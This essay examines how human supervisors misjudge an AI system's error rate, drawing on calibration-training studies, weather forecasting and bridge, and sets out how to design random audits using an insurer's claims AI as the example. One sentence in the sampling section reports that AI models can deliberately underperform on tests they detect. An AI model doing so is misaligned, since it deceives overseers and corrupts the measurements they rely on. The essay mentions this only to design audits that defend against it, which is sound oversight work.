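| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Discrimination, hard slides | Discrimination, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
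| Environmental feedback | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Students who received it mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70% and rarely claimed to be certain. The lecture improved discrimination and raised the share of right answers on hard slides from 57% to 71%, but it also made students more overconfident about the easy slides. The untrained group improved too, and on easy slides neither the drop in overconfidence after performance feedback nor the gain in discrimination after the lecture was clearly larger than the untrained group's change.

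Stone and Opel think the lecture increased overconfidence because students knew they had learned something but had no way of telling how much. An insurer could cause the same overconfidence by briefing its reviewers on the AI's typical errors. The reviewers would probably get better at choosing which claims to check, but they might also assume they now catch nearly everything.

### Later trials

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback. One exercise asks trainees whether they would rather win $1,000 if their answer is right or spin a wheel that pays out with the probability they stated. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence.

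Before and after the course, analysts answered true-or-false questions about city populations and gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were far too narrow before training and improved by about one standard deviation afterwards (d = 1.05). They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, although both were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging when to be confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it can't show how long the effect lasts because most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

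Other trials are more encouraging about transfer. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training, which took under 30 minutes, reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. This suggests that generic training can help in another subject, but the researchers call the result a proof of concept because the effect was small.

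The largest body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. They randomly assigned forecasters to an hour of training or none, and to work alone or in online teams. Training cut overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among those working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those in teams. Most of the change came from lower confidence, though accuracy also rose slightly. The benefit lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months.

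All the forecasters, trained or not, also received scores whenever a question closed. Moore and colleagues suspect that this feedback helped the benefits of training last, but they can't separate the two effects. Extra years of experience did not further improve calibration.

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the tournament for four years, with 213 to 399 forecasters in each year's analysis. The training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the course's principles they had used. The principle most clearly associated with better forecasts was to look up how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters chose when to use it, so this is only a correlation, but the advice is sensible. A supervisor who followed it would need to look up how often the AI has been wrong, which the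 supervisor doesn't know.

Less intensive training has had mixed results. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested feedback from a scoring rule as a replacement for intensive coaching in experiments with 610 and 871 people, and found no improvement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. Participants first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each, then practised with a 94% accurate AI, and finally judged new images alone. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were much less confident than its accuracy justified. Another group saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only its classification of each image.

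Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration, reducing their calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041. The share of right answers rose by about 3 or 4 points in every group. People seem to have mostly copied the AI's hedging, which suited novices who were right about 70% of the time and often claimed to be nearly certain. But anyone who used those cautious probabilities to judge the AI's reliability would have underestimated it.

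### Would it work for people who supervise an AI?

The case for training supervisors depends on three assumptions: that their mistake lies in how they state probabilities, that a skill learned on quiz questions carries over to judging a particular AI, and that the skill still works after that AI changes.

The 0.3% estimate from the insurer's reviewer is too low because the reviewer misses most of the errors. Calibration training teaches people to turn feelings of doubt into numbers, which won't help with errors that caused no doubt.

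Quiz training is also too coarse for error rates this small. When the trained group in the 1980 retest said they were 100% certain, they were right 96% of the time. That was much better than the untrained group's 85%, but their 4% error rate was still twice that of the insurer's AI. They claimed certainty on about one question in ten, or roughly 20 in a session of 200. Over 20 such answers, a person who is wrong 2% of the time and one who is wrong 0.3% of the time would both usually make no mistakes, so the feedback could not show the difference between them.

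The evidence on transfer is more mixed. The football and tournament studies suggest that an hour or less of general training can improve forecasts about specific events, but the 1980 trainees and the intelligence analysts show that transfer can be limited even between similar tasks. People in all of these studies were also judging their own answers, whereas a supervisor has to judge someone else's, often after seeing them. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who had asked an AI for advice. It also describes training people's self-confidence as a relatively unexplored way to improve their reliance on AI.

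A general habit of being less sure may carry over most easily from training, and whether it helps depends on the AI's unknown error rate. Suppose a course persuades the supervisor to raise the estimate from 0.3% to 3% and check every claim. At the costs assumed earlier, the course would be worth $100,000 a month to the insurer if the AI errs on 2% of claims, but would cost it $70,000 a month if the AI errs on only 0.3%. Less confidence in the AI would also worsen the estimate of a supervisor who is already too pessimistic, such as one who finds errors in 6% of the odd-looking claims and assumes that the rest are just as bad.

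The effects of training can last for months, as the retest and the tournament show, but they are not much use if the AI changes. A supervisor can't learn from a course in January that an update in June doubled the error rate. The 1980 trainees barely adjusted when the questions became easier or harder, and people working with an AI may be similarly slow to react. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for measuring trust in AI during use, participants left their trust unchanged on 16 of 25 occasions when the AI got worse.

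### What a short course could fix

A course could still be useful. Some supervisors say the AI is "hardly ever" wrong but have never put a number on it, and an afternoon's practice would probably help them do so. It could also discourage them from saying "never" and get them into the habit of writing down one reason a decision might be wrong before approving it. Some people need no training, so an employer could test everyone first.

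The most valuable lesson might be to give a range, which is the skill the analysts improved most. A supervisor can combine it with the fact that the errors they see are only a share of the errors the AI makes. Suppose the reviewer believes they catch between 10% and 50% of the errors. Dividing 0.3% by each figure puts the AI's error rate between 0.6% and 3%. This range includes both the true rate of 2% and the insurer's break-even rate of 1%. The supervisor would now know that they can't tell from the evidence whether to check every claim, which is better than being wrongly sure that they can.

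Narrowing the range requires ground truth, even for people who handle probabilities perfectly, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. Such people can always expect to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all earlier events. Without those outcomes, they can expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent, so that learning the outcome of one would not change their view of the others.

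A supervisor who is unsure of an AI's error rate can give each claim the right probability of being wrong and still expect those probabilities not to match the results. Suppose the supervisor thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The right probability for each claim is then 3%, but the supervisor expects close to either 1% or 5% of a month's claims to be wrong. Outcomes for a few hundred claims would usually show which rate is correct. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

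People can learn about a particular AI quickly when outcomes are available. In an experiment in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), most people learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI that overstated or understated its confidence, because they found out each time whether it had been right. An employer who has outcomes could even skip training the supervisor and use a formula to correct the supervisor's stated probabilities, as *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* does for people who label medical images.

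To give the reviewer performance feedback about the AI, the insurer would need something like the earlier session in which a senior adjuster reworks 200 claims. If the insurer picked those claims at random, the adjuster would find about four errors. That gives an estimated error rate of 2%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The insurer would have this estimate whether or not the reviewer had written down any probabilities.

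## Why weather forecasters are well calibrated, and how far AI oversight can copy them

Weather forecasters write down probabilities and later see them beside the results, as the insurer's reviewer would have to start doing. The US National Weather Service has included a probability of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* called meteorology unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that people have evaluated in detail.

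There is good evidence that weather forecasters are well calibrated, at least on the questions they answer every day. If regular feedback is the reason, people who supervise an AI could become well calibrated too, provided their employers can give them the same feedback. But it is less clear that feedback is the reason, and some of what forecasters have is very hard to supply to anyone supervising an AI.

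### How well calibrated forecasters are

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on both routine forecasts and experiments in the United States, and concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. ("Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.)

In one of the experiments, Murphy and Winkler (1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*) asked two forecasters at the Denver forecast office for a temperature range with a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider range with a 75% chance. To build these ranges, the forecasters first chose a temperature that the actual temperature was equally likely to fall above or below, then divided the upper and lower parts in the same way. Over 132 forecasts, the 50%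 ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time. The Canadian intelligence analysts, by contrast, gave ranges for city populations that were far too narrow.

Two other forecasters at the same office did worse on a slightly different question. Murphy and Winkler fixed the width of the range at five or nine degrees Fahrenheit and asked how likely it was to contain the temperature. Over 122 forecasts, they gave the five-degree range an average probability of 60%, but it contained the temperature only 46% of the time. They gave the nine-degree range 80%, and it contained the temperature 66% of the time. With only two people in each group, the difference may come from the people rather than the question. Inexperience doesn't explain it, since the four forecasters had worked in weather forecasting for an average of 26 years (Murphy and Winkler,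 1974, *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*).

Rain forecasts are similarly uneven. *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (Sangster and Manker, 1986) compared one experienced forecaster's probabilities with a computer's for 30 places over 62 days. When both gave a 90% chance of rain that night, it rained 89.8% of the time. But it rained on six of the 29 occasions when the forecaster lowered the computer's 10% to 0%.

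Fourteen forecasters in St Louis had trouble with a question similar to the one they answered every day. Murphy and Winkler asked them for the chance of rain at each of five gauges in the metropolitan area and for the chance of rain anywhere in that area. The chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, and it should usually be higher because a shower can miss a gauge. The forecasters gave the area the same probability as the most likely gauge on 89% of occasions, and a lower probability than that gauge on another 8%.

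Someone supervising an AI could easily make the same mistake. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a batch of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong claim. Practice at estimating one of these chances may not help with estimating the other.

### Whether feedback is the reason

A rain forecast refers to a precisely defined event, normally at least 0.01 inch of rain at the official gauge within a stated period. The forecaster records a number because one forecaster's "chance" of rain might mean 50% and another's less than 20%. The gauge then provides an outcome for every forecast, including those where nobody expected rain. Sangster and Manker describe how the verification system supplies the figures for a calibration curve, along with Brier scores for the forecaster and the computer. They point out that a single 40% forecast can't be shown to be right or wrong, so a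 forecaster needs many of them to learn anything.

The forecasters themselves are less precise about what they are predicting. In an online survey of professionals for *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, 43% thought people define the probability of rain with little or no consistency, and only 8% thought the definition was used consistently. The feedback can still be consistent because the gauge applies the same threshold to every forecast.

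In theory, we should expect this feedback to work, because forecasters who know all their earlier outcomes meet Kadane and Lichtenstein's condition for expecting to be calibrated. But that result concerns ideal reasoners. Nearly a decade after the national programme began, Murphy and Winkler's paper on the Denver and St Louis experiments listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments.

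Murphy and Winkler also surveyed forecasters, receiving 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires (*Probability Forecasts*, 1974). They asked, among other things, whether forecasters had access to information about their own accuracy and how it affected their forecasts. The answers can show what forecasters believe about feedback, but not how well calibrated they would have been without it.

Several other things could explain forecasters' calibration. One is statistical guidance, a computer forecast based on how often it rained in the past when a physical model of the atmosphere gave similar results. Leftwich's *Using Skill Scores to Assist Assessment of the “Man-MOS-Met Mix”* describes public rain forecasts as a mixture of this guidance and the forecaster's own judgement. If the guidance is calibrated, a forecaster can be calibrated by copying it. In Sangster and Manker's comparison, it rained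 11.5% of the time when the guidance gave a 10% chance of rain, and 36% of the time when it gave a 30% chance.

Murphy and Winkler tested how much guidance mattered with 15 forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle. The forecasters gave a probability of rain after studying everything except the guidance, then another after seeing it. Seeing the guidance barely changed their answers. In Seattle, the average forecast went from 34.9% to 35.1%, although the guidance averaged 42.8%. Even before they saw the guidance, the Seattle forecasters scored better than it did, while those in Great Falls scored slightly worse. Copying the guidance therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Murphy and Winkler warn that showing it last probably understated its influence. Calibration also looked rough at both offices, perhaps because the forecasters used many of the probabilities only a few times.

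Forecasters also know the base rate, meaning how often an event happens in general. A forecaster who gave the historical frequency of rain in March as the forecast every day that month would be calibrated without knowing anything about the next day's weather. The two Denver forecasters who chose their own ranges were more reliable than forecasts derived from climate records, and their ranges were much narrower. But the records gave them a starting point that the insurer's supervisor doesn't have.

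Long practice seems less important. Sanders (1963) divided forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases from less to more likely and giving each group a probability, which are close to discrimination and calibration. In his analysis of forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, even inexperienced forecasters could do both, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always. Murphy and Winkler instead credit knowledge of meteorology for the performance of their Denver forecasters, who were overconfident at worst, but less so than people in many other experiments. They reason that most participants in those experiments knew little about the subjects they were judging.

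Evidence from bridge suggests that the kind of feedback matters. Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, found that expert players were close to perfectly calibrated about whether a contract (a promise to win a certain number of tricks) would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. Keren distinguished between related and unrelated judgements. Bridge contracts are related because they resemble each other, so the result of one is informative about the next. Judgements about the length of the Nile and the year Mozart was born are unrelated, so learning one answer doesn't help with the other. An AI's decisions on similar claims are related, which is a reason to prefer feedback on real claims to feedback on quizzes.

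But related feedback doesn't always produce calibration. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) studied competitive bridge players who predicted how they would do in each session and received their results afterwards. They remained overconfident, even though they knew how skilled they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias. Perhaps hope affects a prediction about one's own performance more than an estimate about the cards in hand. Similarly, according to Bickel, earlier work found The Weather Channel's longer-term rain forecasts less reliable than its near-term ones, which were relatively well calibrated. A lack of outcomes can't explain the difference, because the outcome of a long-range forecast becomes known just as surely.

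Feedback alone is probably not enough to make people well calibrated, given the results for bridge players and long-range forecasts. It probably helps most when people also have a sound starting estimate and useful information about each case.

### What an AI supervisor lacks

The insurer could copy the paperwork of weather forecasting in an afternoon. The conditions that make the paperwork informative are harder to copy.

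| Condition | Rain forecaster | Insurer's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the event | A fixed amount at an official gauge | A wrong decision, on which two adjusters may disagree |
| Which outcomes become known | All of them, soon afterwards | Claims that somebody reworks, plus a few appeals |
| How common the event is | Common in many places | 2% of claims |
| Starting estimate | Long local records | The supplier's test result and the reviewer's catches |
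| Second opinion | Statistical guidance with a known record | Often only the AI's own stated confidence |
| Stability | The climate usually changes slowly | An update can change the AI overnight |
| Effect of the person's response | None on the rain | Review removes some errors before anyone counts them |

Random audits can supply outcomes, with extra work, and a written rule can settle most arguments about what counts as an error, but errors will still be just as rare. Suppose a forecaster works 150 public forecasting shifts a year and gives three rain forecasts on each, and that it rains after 30% of them. The forecaster sees 450 outcomes a year, of which 135 are rain. If an AI errs on 2% of its claims, someone would have to rework 6,750 claims for the supervisor to see 135 errors.

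A forecast doesn't change the weather, but a supervisor's prediction can lead to extra review, which changes the error rate that an audit later finds. Suppose the supervisor correctly predicts an error rate of 2% and orders extra checking, which removes half the errors. An audit of the decisions that reached customers would then find about 1%, and the prediction would look like an overestimate. The insurer should therefore compare the prediction with the AI's decisions as they stood before review.

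### Why rare errors teach so little

The exception that Sanders found for very rare events applies directly to a fairly reliable AI. Part of the difficulty is that, as the insurer's case showed earlier, the Brier score barely responds to a wrong belief about rare errors. A formula shows why. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and the supervisor gives every output the same probability of error *q*, then

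Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Only the second term depends on the supervisor's belief, and the squared gap between the believed and actual error rates is tiny when both rates are small. When 2% of outputs are wrong, a supervisor who always says 0% scores 0.0200, against 0.0196 for one who always says 2%. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.30, against 0.21 for one who always says 30%. The penalty for believing that the event never happens is therefore 225 times as large for the rain forecaster as for the supervisor.

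A small sample may not even rank the two supervisors correctly. The supervisor who says 2% scores better than the one who says 0% only if more than 1% of the sampled outputs are wrong. When the true rate is 2%, a random sample of 100 contains two or more errors about 60% of the time. It contains exactly one error 27% of the time, which produces a tie, and no errors 13% of the time, in which case the complacent supervisor scores better.

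The logarithmic rule, which Murphy and Winkler also used, is more sensitive than the Brier score. It scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a supervisor who says 0% and then meets an error receives an infinitely bad score. At a true rate of 2%, a supervisor who says 0.3% scores about a fifth worse over the long run than one who says 2%, compared with only about 1.5% worse on the Brier score. But changing the rule adds no evidence. If a sample contains no errors, a forecast of 0.3% will beat one of 2% on either score.

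A simpler method is to have the supervisor predict how many errors an audit will find. In a sample of 1,000 claims, a supervisor who believes the error rate is 0.3% would predict 3 errors, and one who believes it is 2% would predict 20.

### Why rewarding calibration invites hedging

Seidenfeld (1985) argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that scoring calibration over a short run encourages forecasters to hedge, because they can improve their score by stating something other than what they believe. Paying supervisors according to how closely their stated error rates match the results could create the same incentive.

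Suppose it rained on five of the nine days when a forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain. On the tenth day, the forecaster is certain it will stay dry. Forecasting 0% would leave the record for 50% forecasts at five out of nine, which is slightly off, while forecasting 50% would bring it to five out of ten, which is perfect. The forecaster can therefore improve their calibration by giving the public a useless forecast. The Brier score removes this incentive because it penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so on a dry day the dishonest 50% adds 0.25 and the honest 0% adds nothing.

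A supervisor can also hedge by refusing to distinguish between kinds of work. Suppose an insurer audits 200 windscreen claims and 200 injury claims, with true error rates of 0.5% and 8%. It groups the claims by the error rate the supervisor stated for them, then penalises the supervisor by the squared gap between the stated rate and the rate found in the audit, weighted by group size. Even a supervisor who knows both true rates exactly will usually incur some penalty, because audit results vary by chance. Stating 4.25% for all 400 claims halves the expected penalty, because chance variation is smaller in the larger group, but it hides that errors are 16 times as common in injury claims. Stating the two rates honestly would give a better expected Brier score, but only slightly (0.0393 against 0.0407, where lower is better).

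The insurer is therefore choosing between a score that supervisors can game and one that barely changes with their beliefs about rare errors. It can avoid the problem by showing supervisors the comparison instead of basing their pay on it, and by asking them for a separate prediction for each type of claim.

People may still have reasons to shade a prediction when no money depends on it. About half the forecasters in Murphy and Winkler's survey were influenced by how they thought the public interpreted their probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain. A supervisor who expects a high prediction to alarm a manager has a similar reason to lower it.

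### Predicting the audit

Recording a prediction before seeing the result is the part of the forecasters' routine that supervisors can copy most easily. Before each audit, the supervisor writes down the error rate they expect, then compares it with the result afterwards. The evidence for this practice is indirect, since neither the weather forecasters nor the bridge players were supervising an AI. The bridge players also show that people can make predictions, see the results and stay overconfident.

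Suppose the insurer has a senior adjuster rework 200 randomly chosen claims each month. The supervisor uses the errors the reviewer caught to predict an error rate of 0.3%. The AI's true error rate stays at 2%.

| Month | Predicted error rate | Errors found in 200 claims | Rate found | Rate over all audits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
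| 3 | 1.0% | 6 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3 | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The first audit alone discredits the original belief. If the AI really erred on 0.3% of claims, fewer than one audit in 2,000 would find five or more errors among 200 claims. Without a written prediction, the supervisor might have felt that 2.5% was about what they had expected, or accepted the figure without noticing that their checking policy was based on a rate of 0.3%.

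In months two and three, the supervisor makes a new mistake by treating the latest audit result as the true error rate. When the true rate is a steady 2%, chance alone typically moves the result of a 200-claim audit about one percentage point up or down, so the results of 1.0% and 3.0% are both unremarkable. From the fourth month, the supervisor predicts the average rate over all the audits so far, and the predictions become steadier. This would be easier if the prediction form showed that average. The bridge players remembered their results accurately but didn't base their predictions on them, so it may also help to ask the supervisor for a reason whenever a prediction departs from the record.

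After six months, the adjuster has found 23 errors in 1,200 claims. If the AI hasn't changed, its error rate is plausibly between 1.2% and 2.9%. This whole range is above the insurer's break-even rate of 1%, so the supervisor has good reason to pay $10 to check each claim. The single audit of 200 claims discussed earlier could not establish whether the error rate was above break-even.

The audits would have found the same 23 errors without any predictions. Once the supervisor has adopted the running error rate, further predictions add little until the supervisor has a reason to depart from it. Suppose the supplier updates the AI in month seven and the supervisor, who has seen some odd decisions, predicts 4%. The insurer can then begin to learn whether the supervisor's impressions contain information that the old record doesn't. This would take several predictions that depart from the record,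 because a single audit could come out near 4% by luck.

The supervisor should also give a range. The Denver forecasters who chose a range to fit a set probability did better than those who chose a probability to fit a set range, so the form could ask for a range that the supervisor is 90% sure will contain the number of errors in the audit. Even a supervisor who knew that the error rate was 2% would need to answer "between one and seven". All six audits in the table fall inside that range. A supervisor who predicts four errors every month and treats each result of three or five as a correction is reacting to chance variation.

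Two supervisors could make separate predictions and average them. Sanders found that the average forecast of two or more forecasters with similar experience was more skilful than the best individual's. The gain would be smaller at the insurer if both supervisors relied on the same reviewer's 30 catches, because they would probably both predict about 0.3% and averaging would not reduce the error.

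## Random audits: how many outputs to check, and what counts as an error

The monthly audits that corrected the insurance supervisor's belief covered only 200 claims each, compared with the 500 odd-looking claims the reviewer verified. The audits were more informative about the error rate because the insurer chose the claims at random.

In a random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection, however it looks. Odd-looking claims make up 5% of the month's work, so a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them and about 285 ordinary-looking ones. About 6% of the odd-looking claims and 1.8% of the ordinary-looking ones are wrong, which gives about six errors in the sample, or 2%, the true rate. The insurer can estimate this rate without knowing how a claim's appearance relates to its chance of being wrong.

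Statisticians call the distortion from selective checking verification bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of error rates consistent with a set of checks, without any assumption about the unchecked outputs. By that formula, the reviewer's 30 errors in 500 claims are compatible with any error rate from 0.3%, if all the other claims are right, to 95.3%, if they are all wrong. Six errors in a random sample of 300 leave an even wider range, from 0.06% to just over 97%. But because the sample is random, the insurer can calculate how much it is likely to differ from the unchecked claims, and this shows that nearly all of the range is extremely unlikely.

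### Drawing the sample

The insurer should draw the sample after the work is finished, so that nobody takes extra care over claims they know an auditor will see. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, prevents this on a large scale. The *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2026), from CMS, the agency in charge, describes how a contractor samples claims as they enter the system but withholds the selection until other contractors have processed and paid them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Sampling ordinary finished work avoids this problem.

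The auditor should work without seeing the AI's answer. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a human reviewer audited 1,000 of 19,405 research papers that an automated pipeline had classified, and saw neither the AI's labels nor its reasons. Based on the results, the researchers multiplied one of their main counts by about 0.42.

The audit also needs a rule for missing files. If the insurer can't find five of the 300 files and six of the others are wrong, the sample's error rate is between 2% and 3.7%. Replacing the five with files that are easier to find would hide that uncertainty. Under Medicare's harsh rule, the disputed lines on a claim count as errors in full if the contractor doesn't respond to the auditors' findings by the deadline.

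The sample should also come from the outputs that people use. Suppose an AI writes ten drafts of each letter, sends the one it rates highest, and badly overrates 1% of its drafts. An audit of random drafts would find a problem in about 1%. But an overrated draft is more likely to be sent, so nearly 10% of the letters sent could be bad. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general version of this result and recommend auditing only the selected outputs. They cite an automated laboratory that followed an AI's rankings and reported dozens of new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds had been misidentified or were already known.

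### How precise an audit is

Suppose the auditor finds six errors in 300 claims, or 2%. A common way to allow for chance is the Wilson interval:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the rate found, *n* is the number of claims audited and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. Over many audits, about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

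Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which gives 0.4% to 3.6%. It works badly for rare errors, and if the auditor finds no errors, it gives a range of 0% to 0%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against this formula and recommends an exact method, which is slightly more cautious than Wilson's and gives 0.7% to 4.3%. The paper also reports that people who check the quality of labelled data often choose sample sizes without any statistical reason, and that these are often too small.

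The simpler formula is still good enough for planning. For a margin of *m* either way, the insurer needs roughly

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

claims, where *p* is its best guess at the error rate. At 2%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 750 claims and a margin of half a point takes about 3,000. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of it, so 300 claims are almost as informative about a million claims as about 10,000.

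The interval from 300 claims rules out the supervisor's estimate of 0.3%, but it just includes the insurer's break-even rate of 1%, so this audit doesn't quite settle whether to check every claim. Even if each careful rework costs $50, five times as much as a routine check, the audit costs $15,000, whereas acting on the supervisor's estimate costs the insurer $100,000 a month.

Sampling in clumps makes an audit less precise. It may be convenient to pick 30 repair garages at random and audit ten claims from each, but if the AI misreads one garage's invoices, it may get all ten wrong. The 300 claims are then worth only

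300 ÷ (1 + 9*k*)

claims chosen individually, where *k* is the correlation between errors at the same garage. If *k* is 0.5, they are worth about 55. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, gives a similar warning about test cases built from the same template, for which the usual intervals may be too narrow. It also points out that a larger sample only improves knowledge of the population it came from. Auditing 3,000 claims from March instead of 300 would not, by itself, show how the AI will do in April.

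### When the auditor finds nothing

If an AI errs on a share *p* of its outputs, the chance that *n* random checks are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three", and *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives audit sizes from its exact form. A supervisor who checks 300 random claims and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they check only 50 and find none, the 95% bound is about 6%, which should not reassure them much.

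Kaur measures how strongly a clean result favours one error rate over another. Finding no failures in 520 tests is nearly 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. Random audits are therefore a poor way to rule out very rare disasters. To show that its AI wrongly pays a million-dollar claim less than once in 100,000 decisions, the insurer would need about 300,000 clean checks, which means checking every claim for two and a half years.

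Sometimes an organisation only wants to be confident of finding at least one failure if failures are common. To have a chance *c* of finding one, it needs

*n* = ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*)

checks, rounded up. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this calculation for a different kind of audit. They worry that staff at AI companies approve research by AI systems without understanding it. Under their proposal, independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people couldn't use AI to produce their answers. If nobody on the team could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until the team had fixed the problem.

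The table gives their figures for the number of audits needed, with a row added for the insurer's error rate.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the insurer's AI) | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget. It would almost certainly expose a company whose staff failed to understand 25% of their work, but it would measure the failure rate poorly, since one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%. It would also usually miss rarer failures. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), on auditing AI research agents, likewise calculates that 96 trials have only a 62% chance of revealing something that happens 1% of the time.

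The figures in the table apply when auditors choose work at random and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some work because it looks risky, and drop a planned audit if a first look is reassuring. But auditors would have to carry out every audit chosen at random, because dropping the ones that looked fine would make the checking selective again.

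### One sample, ten types of claim

A supervisor who reads that the error rate is 2% will probably ask which types of claim the AI gets wrong most often. Suppose the insurer handles ten types of claim and the auditor checks 30 of each. If the AI got one of the 30 travel claims wrong, the measured error rate is 3.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 16.7%. If it got none wrong, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

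These small samples can also make types with the same error rate look different. Suppose the AI errs on exactly 2% of every type. On average, between five and six of the ten types would show no errors. There is also a 72% chance that at least one type would show two or more, an apparent rate of 6.7% or higher. A supervisor might then send every claim of that type for extra checking and relax about the types with no errors.

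To match the original audit's precision for each type, the auditor would have to check 300 claims of each, or 3,000 in all. Certifying that all ten rates are below 1% takes even more checks. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a type that should fail, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten tests can be as high as 40%. The usual remedy, which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* also uses, is to allow each test only a tenth of the 5% risk, so each type needs 528 checks with no errors instead of 299.

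Yet real error rates can differ widely between types. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* (Ciolek, 2026) reports that 11.8% of Medicare's payments to skilled nursing facilities were improper, against 6.55% of payments overall. An insurer that can't do 3,000 checks could audit the two or three types where a wrong belief would do the most harm and report a single rate for the rest.

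### Passing or failing a batch

An organisation may not need to estimate the error rate if it only has to decide whether the rate is acceptable. In acceptance sampling, which the US military used to judge equipment on delivery, an inspector checks part of a batch and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many defects. The buyer chooses a defect rate it will accept, a higher one it wants to reject, and how often it will tolerate rejecting a batch at the first rate or accepting one at the second.

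Suppose the insurer audits 300 claims a month, and the AI passes if no more than two are wrong. An AI with an error rate of 0.3% would pass 94% of the time, and one with an error rate of 2% would pass 6% of the time. An AI at the break-even rate of 1% would pass 42% of the time.

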